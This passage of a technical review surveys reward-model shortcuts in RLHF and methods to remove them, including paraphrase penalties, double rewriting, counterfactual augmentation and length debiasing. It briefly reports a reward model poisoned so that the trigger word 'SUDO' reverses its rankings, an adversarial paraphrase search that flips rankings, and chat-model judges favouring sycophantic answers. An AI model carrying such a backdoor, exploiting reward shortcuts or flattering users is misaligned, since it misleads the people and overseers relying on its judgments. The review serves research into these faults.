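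However, this regularity is in the test data, and the experiment doesn't show where the models learned to prefer boxes. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models overfit to the formats, but they don't trace the preference to particular training pairs. According to Bharadwaj and colleagues, three of the ten models were trained on the Skywork collection. Those three lost 23, 19 and 13 points, while InternLM2-20B lost none. A similar pattern in the Skywork data would explain the difference, but someone would have to check for it.

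### Training on paraphrases

Wu and colleagues then tried to train the missing invariance into a Llama 3 reward model. They used HelpSteer2, in which people rate individual responses, so the model learned to predict a rating s instead of a choice. Llama-3-70B wrote a paraphrase y′ of each response y. The three versions of the loss were

- standard: (r(y) − s)²
- data augmentation: (r(y) − s)² + (r(y′) − s)²
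- penalty: (r(y) − s)² + 10 · (r(y) − r(y′))²

Suppose a response is rated 3, and the model scores it 2.5 and its paraphrase 3.5. The augmentation loss is 0.5, the same as if the model had scored both versions 2.5, so augmentation doesn't favor agreement between them as such. The penalty version does, because its loss is 10.25 when the scores differ by a point and 0.25 when they agree.

The table shows the results on Chat Hard, the closest chat comparisons in RewardBench. The last two columns split the drop in accuracy by type of alteration.

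| Training | Original pairs | Altered pairs | Drop | Drop from paraphrase | Drop from other alterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 70.6% | 54.1% | 16.6 | 6.6 | 17.1 |
| Data augmentation | 67.5% | 54.6% | 12.9 | 6.8 | 13.3 |
| Penalty | 66.4% | 57.7% | 8.7 | 6.4 | 8.9 |

The penalty roughly halved the drop in accuracy from original to altered pairs, but more than half of that improvement came from lower accuracy on the original pairs, which fell by 4.2 points. Accuracy on the altered pairs rose by 3.6 points. On safety questions, the penalty reduced accuracy on both, from 84.6% to 78.9% on original pairs and from 75.3% to 73.1% on altered ones, so the smaller drop there is not an improvement. The results were better on ordinary chat, where the penalized model lost 3.1 points on original pairs and gained 4.3 on altered ones, and on reasoning, where it lost 1.7 and gained 3.2.

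Wu and colleagues consider accuracy on altered pairs a better guide to quality than accuracy on the original benchmark, which may reward overfitting. The boxed answers support this view for mathematics. It is less clear that shortcuts alone explain the drop in accuracy on safety questions.

Training the model only on paraphrases also helped with typos, misleading instructions and altered code. On Chat Hard, it helped more with these than with paraphrases, where the drop hardly changed. The penalty may make scores less sensitive to surface detail in general, but in close comparisons a paraphrase may alter the details that separate the two responses.

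The penalty makes near-copies score alike, which is only half of what robustness to clones requires.

The penalized model also led to somewhat better responses, both in best-of-64 sampling and from a policy trained on the selected responses. A Llama-3-70B judge preferred these responses to the standard model's in up to 59% of comparisons. Among responses of nearly equal length, it preferred them in 52% to 58% of comparisons, with only 100 to 250 comparisons per setting. The same Llama model had written the training paraphrases, so human ratings would be a more independent check.

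### Rewriting twice

Comparing a reward model's average scores for long and short responses doesn't isolate the effect of length, because the long responses may also be more accurate. Asking a language model to lengthen each response and change nothing else removes that problem, but the rewriter makes other changes too.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this with movie reviews in *RATE*. They added typos to reviews that started with a vowel, then had GPT-4o rewrite the reviews so that they no longer started with one. The first letter should make no difference to the reward. One review with typos scored −7.6 and its rewrite −5.6, but GPT-4o had also corrected the typos without being asked, so the two-point difference doesn't show that starting with a vowel lowers the reward.

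Their remedy is to rewrite the rewrite, restoring the original feature, and to compare the two rewritten versions:

effect = r(second rewrite, feature restored) − r(first rewrite, feature removed).

The second rewrite of the review started with a vowel again, had no typos, and also scored −5.6, so the estimated effect was zero. Across all the reviews, the estimate from two rewrites stayed near zero however many typos the researchers added, while the estimate from a single rewrite got steadily worse.

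Reber and colleagues prove that the method gives the right average under two assumptions. The rewriter's unwanted changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their effect on the reward must simply add to the effect of everything else. GPT-4o corrects typos in both directions, so those changes meet the first assumption.

Length is harder to test by rewriting, because lengthening a response may add padding and shortening it may remove a fact. *RewardExplainer* (2026) gives some evidence that the direction of a rewrite matters. On a scale of 1 to 10, GPT-5-mini gave ordinary rewrites an average of 9.4 when they added a feature and 8.0 when they removed one. A second AI rater found a similar gap. Rewriting a response twice cancels only the errors that both directions share.

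When Reber and colleagues applied the method to leading reward models of 2024, they found a much smaller effect of length than a plain comparison of long and short responses suggested. They conclude that reported length bias may be mainly an artifact of such comparisons. This is a reason to be careful with these comparisons when auditing finished models, although even a small effect of length can matter in best-of-N selection.

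NCSOFT developed a model to reduce several biases of FsfairX, including length bias. The method also showed that the improvement on length was smaller than it had seemed, and that the new model may have started to penalize complexity.

### Five features and the data behind them

Bharadwaj and colleagues used double rewriting to make the counterfactual pairs that their human participants judged. They gave the same kind of pairs to four scalar reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on the Skywork collection. They tested length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness (many broad claims in place of a few specific ones).

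They also counted these features in 2,500 examples from the Skywork data, so their study is one of the most direct tests of whether imbalances in preference data predict what a reward model scores highly.

| Feature | Chosen in the training data when only one response had it | Reward models prefer the version with more of it | People prefer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| List structure | 65.5% | 89.5% | About as often as the models |
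| Jargon | 54.4% | 47.5% | 20.9% |
| Sycophancy | 47% | Slightly less often than people | About 50% |
| Greater length | 46% | 60.1% | 33.7% |
| Vagueness | 4% | About 61% | Much less often than the models |

The counts predict the models' preference well only for lists. They also fit sycophancy, but there neither the data nor the models show a strong preference. The data slightly favor jargon, while the models slightly disfavor it. For length and vagueness, the counts predict the opposite of what the models prefer.

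Bharadwaj and colleagues also correlated the difference in each feature with the choices. On the rewritten pairs, the average correlation across the five features was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the reward models. The gap was largest for length, at −0.09 for people and +0.67 for the models. In the training data, the correlation between length and the labels was close to the −0.09 found for people.

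They interpret this as models amplifying subtle artifacts in the data. That fits the result for lists, where a 65.5% imbalance became an 89.5% preference, but it doesn't fit the result for length. The data slightly favored shorter responses, so amplification would have made the models favor them more strongly.

Under the earlier formula for a linear reward model, a feature that is slightly rarer in chosen responses can still get a positive weight if it is correlated with lower quality in that dataset. This could be true of Skywork, which includes a dataset built to counter known biases. But the models may instead have inherited a bias toward length from pretraining, and the counts don't show which explanation is correct.

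The result for vagueness may partly reflect the rewriting. The instructions for making a response vaguer asked for a broad overview that touched on many aspects of the topic. In the paper's printed example, the vague version is a series of points with headings and the specific version is prose. If many pairs looked like this, the models' bias toward structure would have increased their apparent bias toward vagueness. Rewriting twice would not correct this, because the headings appear only when a response is made vaguer.

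A reward model could also prefer jargon as rarely as people do and still choose it in the wrong cases. On the jargon pairs, the reward models disagreed with the human majority slightly more than half the time. Given the two preference rates in the table, they would have disagreed on 49% of pairs if their choices had been unrelated to people's.

When used as judges, the general chat models GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet preferred the sycophantic version about 75% to 85% of the time, while people were evenly split.

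### Adding counterexamples

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct the reward models with counterfactual data augmentation. They took Skywork pairs in which neither response had a given feature, asked GPT-4o to add the feature to the rejected response, and kept the chosen response as the preferred one. They trained the models further on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs per feature. For lists and jargon, they also included some ordinary examples.

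On average, the gap between the models' and people's preference rates fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points, and disagreement on individual pairs fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Disagreement fell by 17 points for jargon and 23 for vagueness, but the changes for the other three features were too small to distinguish from chance. Accuracy on RewardBench stayed about the same.

The labels explain both the gains and a weakness. Pairs labeled as ties teach a model to ignore a feature, but in these new pairs the feature always loses, so the model learns to penalize it. This helps with jargon, which people mostly reject too. People like lists, however, and disagreement about lists rose from 12.6% to 17.3%, though that increase could be noise.

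Training on length, jargon and vagueness together also worked. The models' preference for the longer version fell from 60.1% to 45.2%, still above the human rate of 33.7%. Their preference for jargon fell to about 23%, close to the human rate. RewardBench accuracy dropped by about 0.9%.

### Paraphrases chosen to reverse a ranking

Testing with ordinary paraphrases measures how often a reward model's ranking changes by accident. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) instead searches for paraphrases that change it. The researchers started with pairs that a reward model ranked correctly and measured which words most affected each response's score. They had GPT-4o replace those words with words of similar meaning, and repeated the process until the ranking reversed. This search finds weaknesses that a policy might reach under optimization, but it doesn't measure how common they are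 in everyday text.

The researchers then looked for signs of the reversals inside the models using a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a model's internal activity as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. For Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B on pairs from HH-RLHF, a small classifier using these features distinguished reversed pairs from the originals with 94.6% accuracy. The same kind of classifier using the model's raw internal activity scored 50.9%, about the same as guessing.

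This suggests that the reversals have a recognizable internal cause, which the researchers describe as reliance on predictive but brittle features. But the classifier may also have succeeded partly by recognizing GPT-4o's word choice. Paraphrases that left the ranking unchanged would be a good control.

Repairing the rankings was harder than detecting the reversals. The researchers trained a small correction to the score, based on the sparse features, without retraining the reward model. For the same Skywork model, the correction restored 20.5% of the rankings that paraphrases had reversed and kept 93.8% of the original correct ones. Across the study's four models, the share restored on HH-RLHF ranged from 20.5% to 65.3%.

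The correction worked much better when the alteration was a stock phrase. The researchers ended the better answer with a warning that it might be harmful and the worse answer with a statement that it was safe. The correction restored 81.3% of the Skywork model's reversed rankings. A stock phrase probably disturbs the same few features every time, while each paraphrase disturbs different ones.

The fourth model failed in the same way because of a pattern planted in its training data. In that data, 10% of the examples were poisoned, so the word "SUDO" in the prompt could reverse the model's ranking. Suppressing the most affected sparse features restored 95.1% of the reversed rankings on HH-RLHF.

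### When the two versions aren't equally good

Paraphrases are rarely equal in quality. One may read more smoothly, drop a qualification or change the tone, and a reward model that scores it differently for that reason is working correctly. The stock phrases are an extreme case, because a correct answer is arguably worse when followed by a warning that it may be misleading. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* nevertheless treats these phrases as preserving meaning.

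Comparing rankings before and after rewriting helps only when the rewriting changes the quality of both responses equally. If paraphrasing lowers the quality of the better response by 0.3 and raises that of the worse one by 0.3, a true margin of 1 shrinks to 0.4 and the ranking should hold, but a true margin of 0.5 becomes −0.1 and the ranking should reverse. A reversal on a close pair is therefore weak evidence against a model, and Chat Hard consists of close pairs.

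The same problem affects training. When paraphrases differ in quality, penalizing differences between their scores teaches the model to ignore real differences, as mislabeled ties do. This could explain some of the accuracy that Wu and colleagues' model lost on the original pairs.

Automatic checks can miss edits that make an answer worse. *DynaCF* (2026), which uses edited responses to find shortcuts during training, mainly checks how many words an edit preserves. It sets a stricter threshold for mathematics and code, where small edits can change correctness. But changing one word can also ruin an ordinary answer, as with the egg answers.

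It is more reliable to ask people to judge the rewritten pairs, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did. Their finding that models favor padding more than people do doesn't depend on the two versions being equal, because it compares the models with human choices on the same texts. Wu and colleagues made only small manual checks of their paraphrases. Some of their other results need no such check, because readers can't see the difference between look-alike letters, and swapping the format of two final answers doesn't make the wrong one right.

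Another way to avoid the objection is to reword the prompt and leave the response unchanged. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) does this with reward models that score a robot's recorded attempt at a task against a written goal. The models often gave the same recording different rewards when the goal was paraphrased, and neither larger size nor explicit reasoning solved the problem. AI validators screened the paraphrases for equal meaning and may have missed some differences, but the robot's behavior was the same under every wording. In best-of-N selection, the models whose rewards changed less under paraphrase chose attempts that made more actual progress toward the goal.

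## Training experiments that impose an invariance

If reward models learn shortcuts because preference data lack certain symmetries, training on data with those symmetries should remove the shortcuts. Training on ties, which are pairs of equally good responses, does remove a shortcut when researchers create both the shortcut and the ties. Penalizing score differences between paraphrases has had mixed results. Ordinary preference data are harder to correct because nobody has a full list of the shortcuts or a ready supply of ties.

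### Answers borrowed from other prompts

To train their robust reward model, Liu and colleagues shuffle the dataset twice, which gives each prompt its own two responses and four from two other prompts. These six responses form 15 pairs: the original one, eight that pair an on-topic response with an off-topic one, and six with two off-topic responses. The original pair keeps its label. An on-topic response always beats an off-topic one, even if labelers rejected the on-topic response in the original pair, and two off-topic responses tie.

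Suppose another prompt asks when tax returns are due, and labelers chose a long answer with the date in bold over a short, plain one. As responses to the egg prompt, the two tax answers tie, and "About four minutes" ranks above both. It is wrong, but it addresses the question, and Liu and colleagues assume that a rejected response is still an acceptable attempt.

The long tax answer now wins under one prompt and ties or loses under another, though its length and bold type are the same. In the original data, the longer response won about 60% of the time. When an on-topic response is paired with an off-topic one, the longer response should win half the time. Adding eight of these pairs for every original one therefore lowers the accuracy of a model that always picks the longer response from 60% to about 51%.

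Most of the new pairs are easy, so Liu and colleagues ran an ordinary reward model on half of them and kept those where its predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. This left about a third of the pairs they checked. They trained a pairwise judge from Google's Gemma-2-9b on the enlarged data. Its average accuracy on RewardBench was 84.15%, compared with 80.61% for the ordinary model. Accuracy on Chat Hard rose from 51.5% to 65.6%, but accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. The comparison is slightly uneven because the judge trained on 2.4 million examples and the ordinary model on 700,000, though the extra examples needed no new human labels.

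The ties contributed little. Liu and colleagues trained a policy on each reward model's labels and measured its length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4. The win rate was 33.5% with the ordinary reward model, 52.5% with the robust one, and 51.7% with a version that had no ties. Most of the improvement apparently came from the pairs in which an on-topic answer wins.

In another test, the researchers planted an artifact by adding "Sure, here is the response:" to a random 10% of chosen responses. In the original pairs, a response with this opening always beats one without it. Under the labeling rules, and before any filtering, the shuffled pairs reduce its win rate to about 56%. The researchers trained both kinds of model on the altered data, then added the opening to a random share of new responses and let each model pick the best of 8 or 64. A model that ignored the opening would pick responses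 with it about as often as the researchers had added it. The robust model favored the opening less than the ordinary one.

Training a reward model on answers borrowed from other prompts can't correct every shortcut it learns. For example, whether a response flatters the user depends on the prompt as well as the response. If a user gives an opinion about eggs, an answer borrowed from a question about taxes neither agrees nor disagrees with it, so that answer can't help correct a preference for flattery.

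### Pairs that differ in one quality

A model can tell an answer about eggs from one about taxes without learning anything about cooking times. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) adds harder pairs with a method called Crome. The language model Gemini 2.0 Flash lists the qualities that matter for a prompt, such as accuracy, then makes a response better or worse in one of them while changing as little else as possible. In the resulting pairs, the original is preferred to the worsened version, and the improved version is preferred to the original.

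Crome trains a reward model on pairs in which Gemini has improved one answer. The improved answer may also be longer, so training on these pairs could make the model prefer longer answers. To prevent this, Crome also shows these pairs, along with original ones, under an unrelated prompt and labels them as ties. Suppose Gemini corrects "About four minutes" to "About ten minutes, because the yolk needs time to set". The correction wins when the prompt asks how long to boil an egg. When the prompt asks for the capital of Australia, the two answers tie, so the model learns not to reward the extra words.

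Srivastava and colleagues compared three kinds of scalar reward model, using the same original labels from UltraFeedback. The table gives average accuracy on RewardBench.

| Base model | Ordinary | Robust reward model | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 79.1% | 83.5% | 85.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.7% | 78.2% | 80.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 65.5% | 67.0% | 72.5% |

Much of Crome's lead came from safety questions. On Chat Hard, the robust reward model did better with two of the three base models. Its accuracy on reasoning also rose with two of them, so the method does not always cause the drop in reasoning accuracy that Liu and colleagues saw.

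Crome has an advantage over the robust reward model even though they share labels, because its rewrites also contain Gemini's knowledge of what makes an answer good. When the weaker Gemma-3-27B wrote them instead, Crome's lead, measured with pairwise judges, shrank from 5.3 points to 2.6. Srivastava and colleagues take the remaining lead as a sign that the method does more than pass on the rewriter's knowledge. That is reasonable, but about half of the original lead seems to have depended on using the stronger rewriter.

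They also rebuilt reWordBench, the set of altered pairs described earlier. Accuracy on the altered pairs was 19.8% lower for Crome's judge and 21.5% lower for the robust reward model, relative to each model's accuracy on the original pairs. Crome was more accurate on the altered pairs mainly because it was more accurate on the original ones.

Ties mattered more in Crome than in the robust reward model, and adding any kind of tie that the researchers tried improved on training with the rewrites alone. This is probably because the robust reward model's on-topic and off-topic pairs already balance surface features, while rewrites that improve one quality do not. A theorem in the paper suggests that Crome needs only slightly more examples as the number of spurious features grows. But the theorem assumes that changing a quality never changes a surface feature, and the ties are used partly to correct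 for such changes.

### Shortcuts as a group of edits

Ye and colleagues treat edits such as lengthening a response as a mathematical group, in which any two edits combine into a third. Their group-invariant kernel, a function that measures how similar two responses are, averages an ordinary similarity measure over all edited versions of both responses, so no edit in the group can change the result. For example, two answers about eggs would be exactly as similar after one of them gained a paragraph of padding.

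Averaging over every possible edit is not feasible. In practice, Ye and colleagues score each response on a list of features. A program counts characters and measures variety of vocabulary, and GPT-4o rates features such as sycophancy from 0 to 10. The similarity of two responses is then

K = Σ α_j · exp(−d_j² / ω_j²),

where d_j is their difference in feature j, ω_j sets how quickly similarity falls with that difference, and the weights α_j add up to 1. K is 1 if the responses match on every feature and close to 0 if they differ widely. The training loss for a pair is

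−log σ(margin − λ₁K) + λ₂R,

where R adds up the squared correlations between the reward and each feature in a batch of examples.

The first term encourages a larger margin when the shortcuts cannot explain the choice. Its effect is small because λ₁ never exceeds 0.1. At a margin of 1, it strengthens the push toward the chosen response by at most 8%. The second term more directly discourages rewards that rise or fall with a shortcut. K lacks the theoretical kernel's invariance, since padding one answer changes its character count and therefore K. The rated features also include helpfulness, which a reward model should track.

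On RM-Bench, the trained model's scores had almost no correlation with length, tone or sycophancy. Yet it ranked 90.6% of the easy pairs correctly and only 46.9% of the hard ones, in which the correct response has the plainer style. A model that ignored style would do about equally well on both. The correlations, like Wu's for length, pool different prompts, so they can miss a preference for style within a prompt. The model may also have relied on formatting, which RM-Bench varies but the list of features did not include.

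Most of the rival models in this study had different base models or training data, so small differences in accuracy mean little. The closest comparison is an ordinary reward model of similar size from the project that assembled the training data. It scored 84.7% on RewardBench, against 87.8% for the new model.

A correlation penalty can also miss a curved relation between a feature and the reward. If answers of 50, 100 and 150 words score 0, 1 and 0, the correlation between length and score is zero, although length fully determines the score. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) therefore trains a second network to predict the unwanted feature from the reward model's internal representation, and penalizes the reward model when that network succeeds. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*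 (2025) addresses only length, and uses a small model to fit the relation between length and reward instead of assuming a straight line.

### Giving some pairs more weight

Another approach keeps the original pairs and changes how much each one counts. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, first trained an ordinary reward model from Gemma 2 9B on 74,508 Skywork pairs. They then sampled many slightly different versions of its weights and recorded the loss of each version on every training pair and on the easy, normal and hard parts of RM-Bench. For each pair, they estimated

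effect on a benchmark loss = −Cov(benchmark loss, loss on this pair − average training loss).

If the versions that fit a pair better also tend to do better on hard comparisons, the covariance is positive, and giving the pair more weight should lower the loss there. The researchers solved for the smallest change in weights that would raise the loss on easy comparisons and lower it on hard ones, then trained a new model with those weights. For the 5.3% of pairs whose weight came out negative, they swapped the label and used the weight's absolute value.

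*DynaCF* also reweights pairs, but updates the weights during training. It uses a program to strip surface features such as formatting from the chosen response, then measures how far the margin moves. If an answer wins by 2 as a list and by 1.4 as plain text, the shift is 0.6 and the pair's weight falls from 1 to 0.4. The weight falls further if the ranking reverses, though never below 0.1.

Both studies include an ordinary model with the same base model and training data, so comparisons in this table are fair only between rows with the same base model.

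| Base model and training | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, ordinary | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B, patterning with 3 targets | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B, patterning with 15 targets | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary | 91.3% | 74.4% | 41.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, *DynaCF* | 91.1% | 78.2% | 50.0% |

The first version of patterning lowered accuracy on easy pairs and raised it on hard ones, leaving the overall average almost unchanged. This is expected if a model stops using style and learns nothing new about content. The effect varied widely by subject. On chat, accuracy became nearly equal on easy and hard pairs, at about 66%, but on code it stayed at 73% on easy pairs and 29% on hard ones.

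*DynaCF* improved accuracy on hard pairs without reducing it on easy ones. It also improved accuracy by 3.8 points on normal pairs, where both responses have the same style, so dropping a style preference probably doesn't fully explain the improvement. When the weights were computed from measurements made before training, accuracy on hard pairs was only 38.5%, worse than with no intervention, presumably because the model had not yet learned its shortcuts. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring effects on a fully trained model.

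Patterning also unexpectedly lowered accuracy on easy pairs from 96.3% to 52.2% for safety prompts that a chatbot should answer. Wang and colleagues traced much of this drop to 2,112 training pairs in which labelers had preferred an answer to a refusal less than half as long. The extra length in these pairs came from answering the question, but the method had cut their average weight to 0.27. Restoring that weight to 1 reduced the drop in accuracy from 44 points to 13 and kept the gain on hard pairs.

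With 15 targets, one for each combination of subject and difficulty, patterning largely avoided this damage. But it lowered accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 4.3 points, compared with 1.4 for the simpler version. RewardBench 2 is the more independent check, because the researchers used RM-Bench both to set the targets and to measure the result. However, they also consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing their settings.

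The weights computed for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model raised accuracy on hard pairs by 14 to 16 points in smaller and larger Gemma models, but by 3 points in a Llama model. The weights may therefore correct how Gemma models learn from the data as much as they correct a fault in the data itself. Computing them took about 2,000 hours on recent NVIDIA chips.

### Making length count for nothing

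Two older methods target only length. Singhal and colleagues tested one, which balances the training data so that the longer response wins half the time. The other, ODIN (2024), gives the reward model two output heads, which are separate final layers on the same network. Training makes one head follow length and keeps the other uncorrelated with length, and developers then use only the second head.

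Both methods can turn a fair reward model into one that penalizes length. Suppose labelers judge only quality, and the longer response wins 60% of the time because better answers tend to be longer. A developer balances the data by discarding a third of the pairs that the longer response won. When two responses are equally good, the longer one now wins only 40% of the time, because the developer removed some of its wins and none of its losses. A reward model trained on this data will learn a penalty of about 0.41 for being longer.

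Removing the correlation between reward and length has a similar effect. If quality and length have a correlation of 0.6, a perfect reward, equal to quality, has the same correlation with length. To bring it to zero, the model has to subtract 0.6 units of length for every unit of quality, with both features standardized. A longer answer then scores lower than a shorter one of equal quality. If made strong enough, the penalties of Ye and colleagues and Li and colleagues would also remove this legitimate association between reward and length.

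In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) measured the downside of imposing length invariance on WebGPT, a dataset of human comparisons, using the same base model throughout. They divided the test pairs into a length-sensitive group, meant to represent questions that call for a full answer, and a length-neutral group.

| Reward model | Overall accuracy | Correlation of reward with length | Errors, length-neutral | Errors, length-sensitive |
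|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 0.51 | 64.2% | 19.5% |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | −0.11 | 37.2% | 44.3% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | −0.07 | 39.1% | 45.1% |
| Adaptive | 63.2% | −0.02 | 46.6% | 30.5% |

Both older methods more than doubled the errors on length-sensitive pairs and lowered overall accuracy. The test itself may account for part of the increase in errors, because the researchers grouped pairs by the relative lengths of the chosen and rejected responses, not by judging what each prompt needed. Any model that stops rewarding length will make more errors on pairs where the chosen response is longer. The drop in overall accuracy is better evidence that length carried useful information about the labels.

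Bu and colleagues proposed the adaptive model in the last row. It keeps both heads and adds a third that uses the prompt to set how much the length score counts. The model can then favor a fuller answer when asked for an explanation suitable for a five-year-old, and a short one when asked what makes garlic spicy. The invariance applies only where length seems irrelevant. But the third head learns this weighting from the same labels, so if labelers like padding on some kind of question, the model can learn to reward it there.

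Whether removing length looks like progress can depend on the measure. In Liu and colleagues' policy comparison, ODIN had a higher length-adjusted win rate than the ordinary reward model (48.3% to 33.5%) but a lower unadjusted one (37.1% to 41.1%). The adjusted rate discounts length for every prompt, much as ODIN does, so it doesn't show whether some prompts needed the longer answer.

In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee generate counterfactual pairs designed to separate content quality from verbosity, instead of suppressing length. This could let a model penalize padding and still credit detail, provided that the pairs do separate the two.

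### Which methods need a named shortcut

A developer can use most of these methods only after deciding which features should not count.

| Method | What someone must specify | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Robust reward model | No shortcut | Same original labels, but over three times as many examples |
| Crome | No shortcut, but a language model must list the qualities that matter | Same labels and base models, plus a language model's rewrites |
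| Ye and colleagues | Each shortcut and a way to score it | Mostly models with other data or base models |
| Patterning | A benchmark in which the shortcut helps on some pairs and hurts on others | Same data and base model, five runs each |
| *DynaCF* | Rules for editing surface features | Same data and base model |
| Length balancing and ODIN | Length | Same data and base model |

Some researchers try to find the core features inside the model without listing the shortcuts to ignore or the qualities to reward. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, split the model's internal representation into two parts and compute the reward from only one. A second network learns to predict the labels from the other part, and training removes from that part the information that makes the prediction possible. Training also makes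 the part used for the reward as compact as possible.

They report less sensitivity to length and sycophancy, but the split doesn't explain why. It sorts features by whether they predict the labels, and a shortcut does predict them. If chosen responses tend to be longer, keeping length in the part that determines the reward helps predict the labels. The improvement may come from the compactness requirement, which could remove a shortcut that adds little to the prediction.

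*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) proves the conditions under which the core features can be recovered. Given a named shortcut, the method keeps only the factors that are statistically independent of it. If detailed answers tend to be longer, naming length as the shortcut would therefore discard detail too.

When no shortcut is named, their theorem relies on differences between labelers. Suppose one labeler rewards accuracy and length, and another rewards accuracy and bold type. Accuracy is the only feature they share, so it can be identified as the core one. The proof requires that every labeler care about all the core features and that no spurious feature influence every labeler. It also assumes that rewards are linear in the underlying features and that labelers' weights vary enough. Pooling the labels would erase the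 differences the method needs. If every labeler favors longer answers, the theorem gives no way to distinguish length from a core feature.
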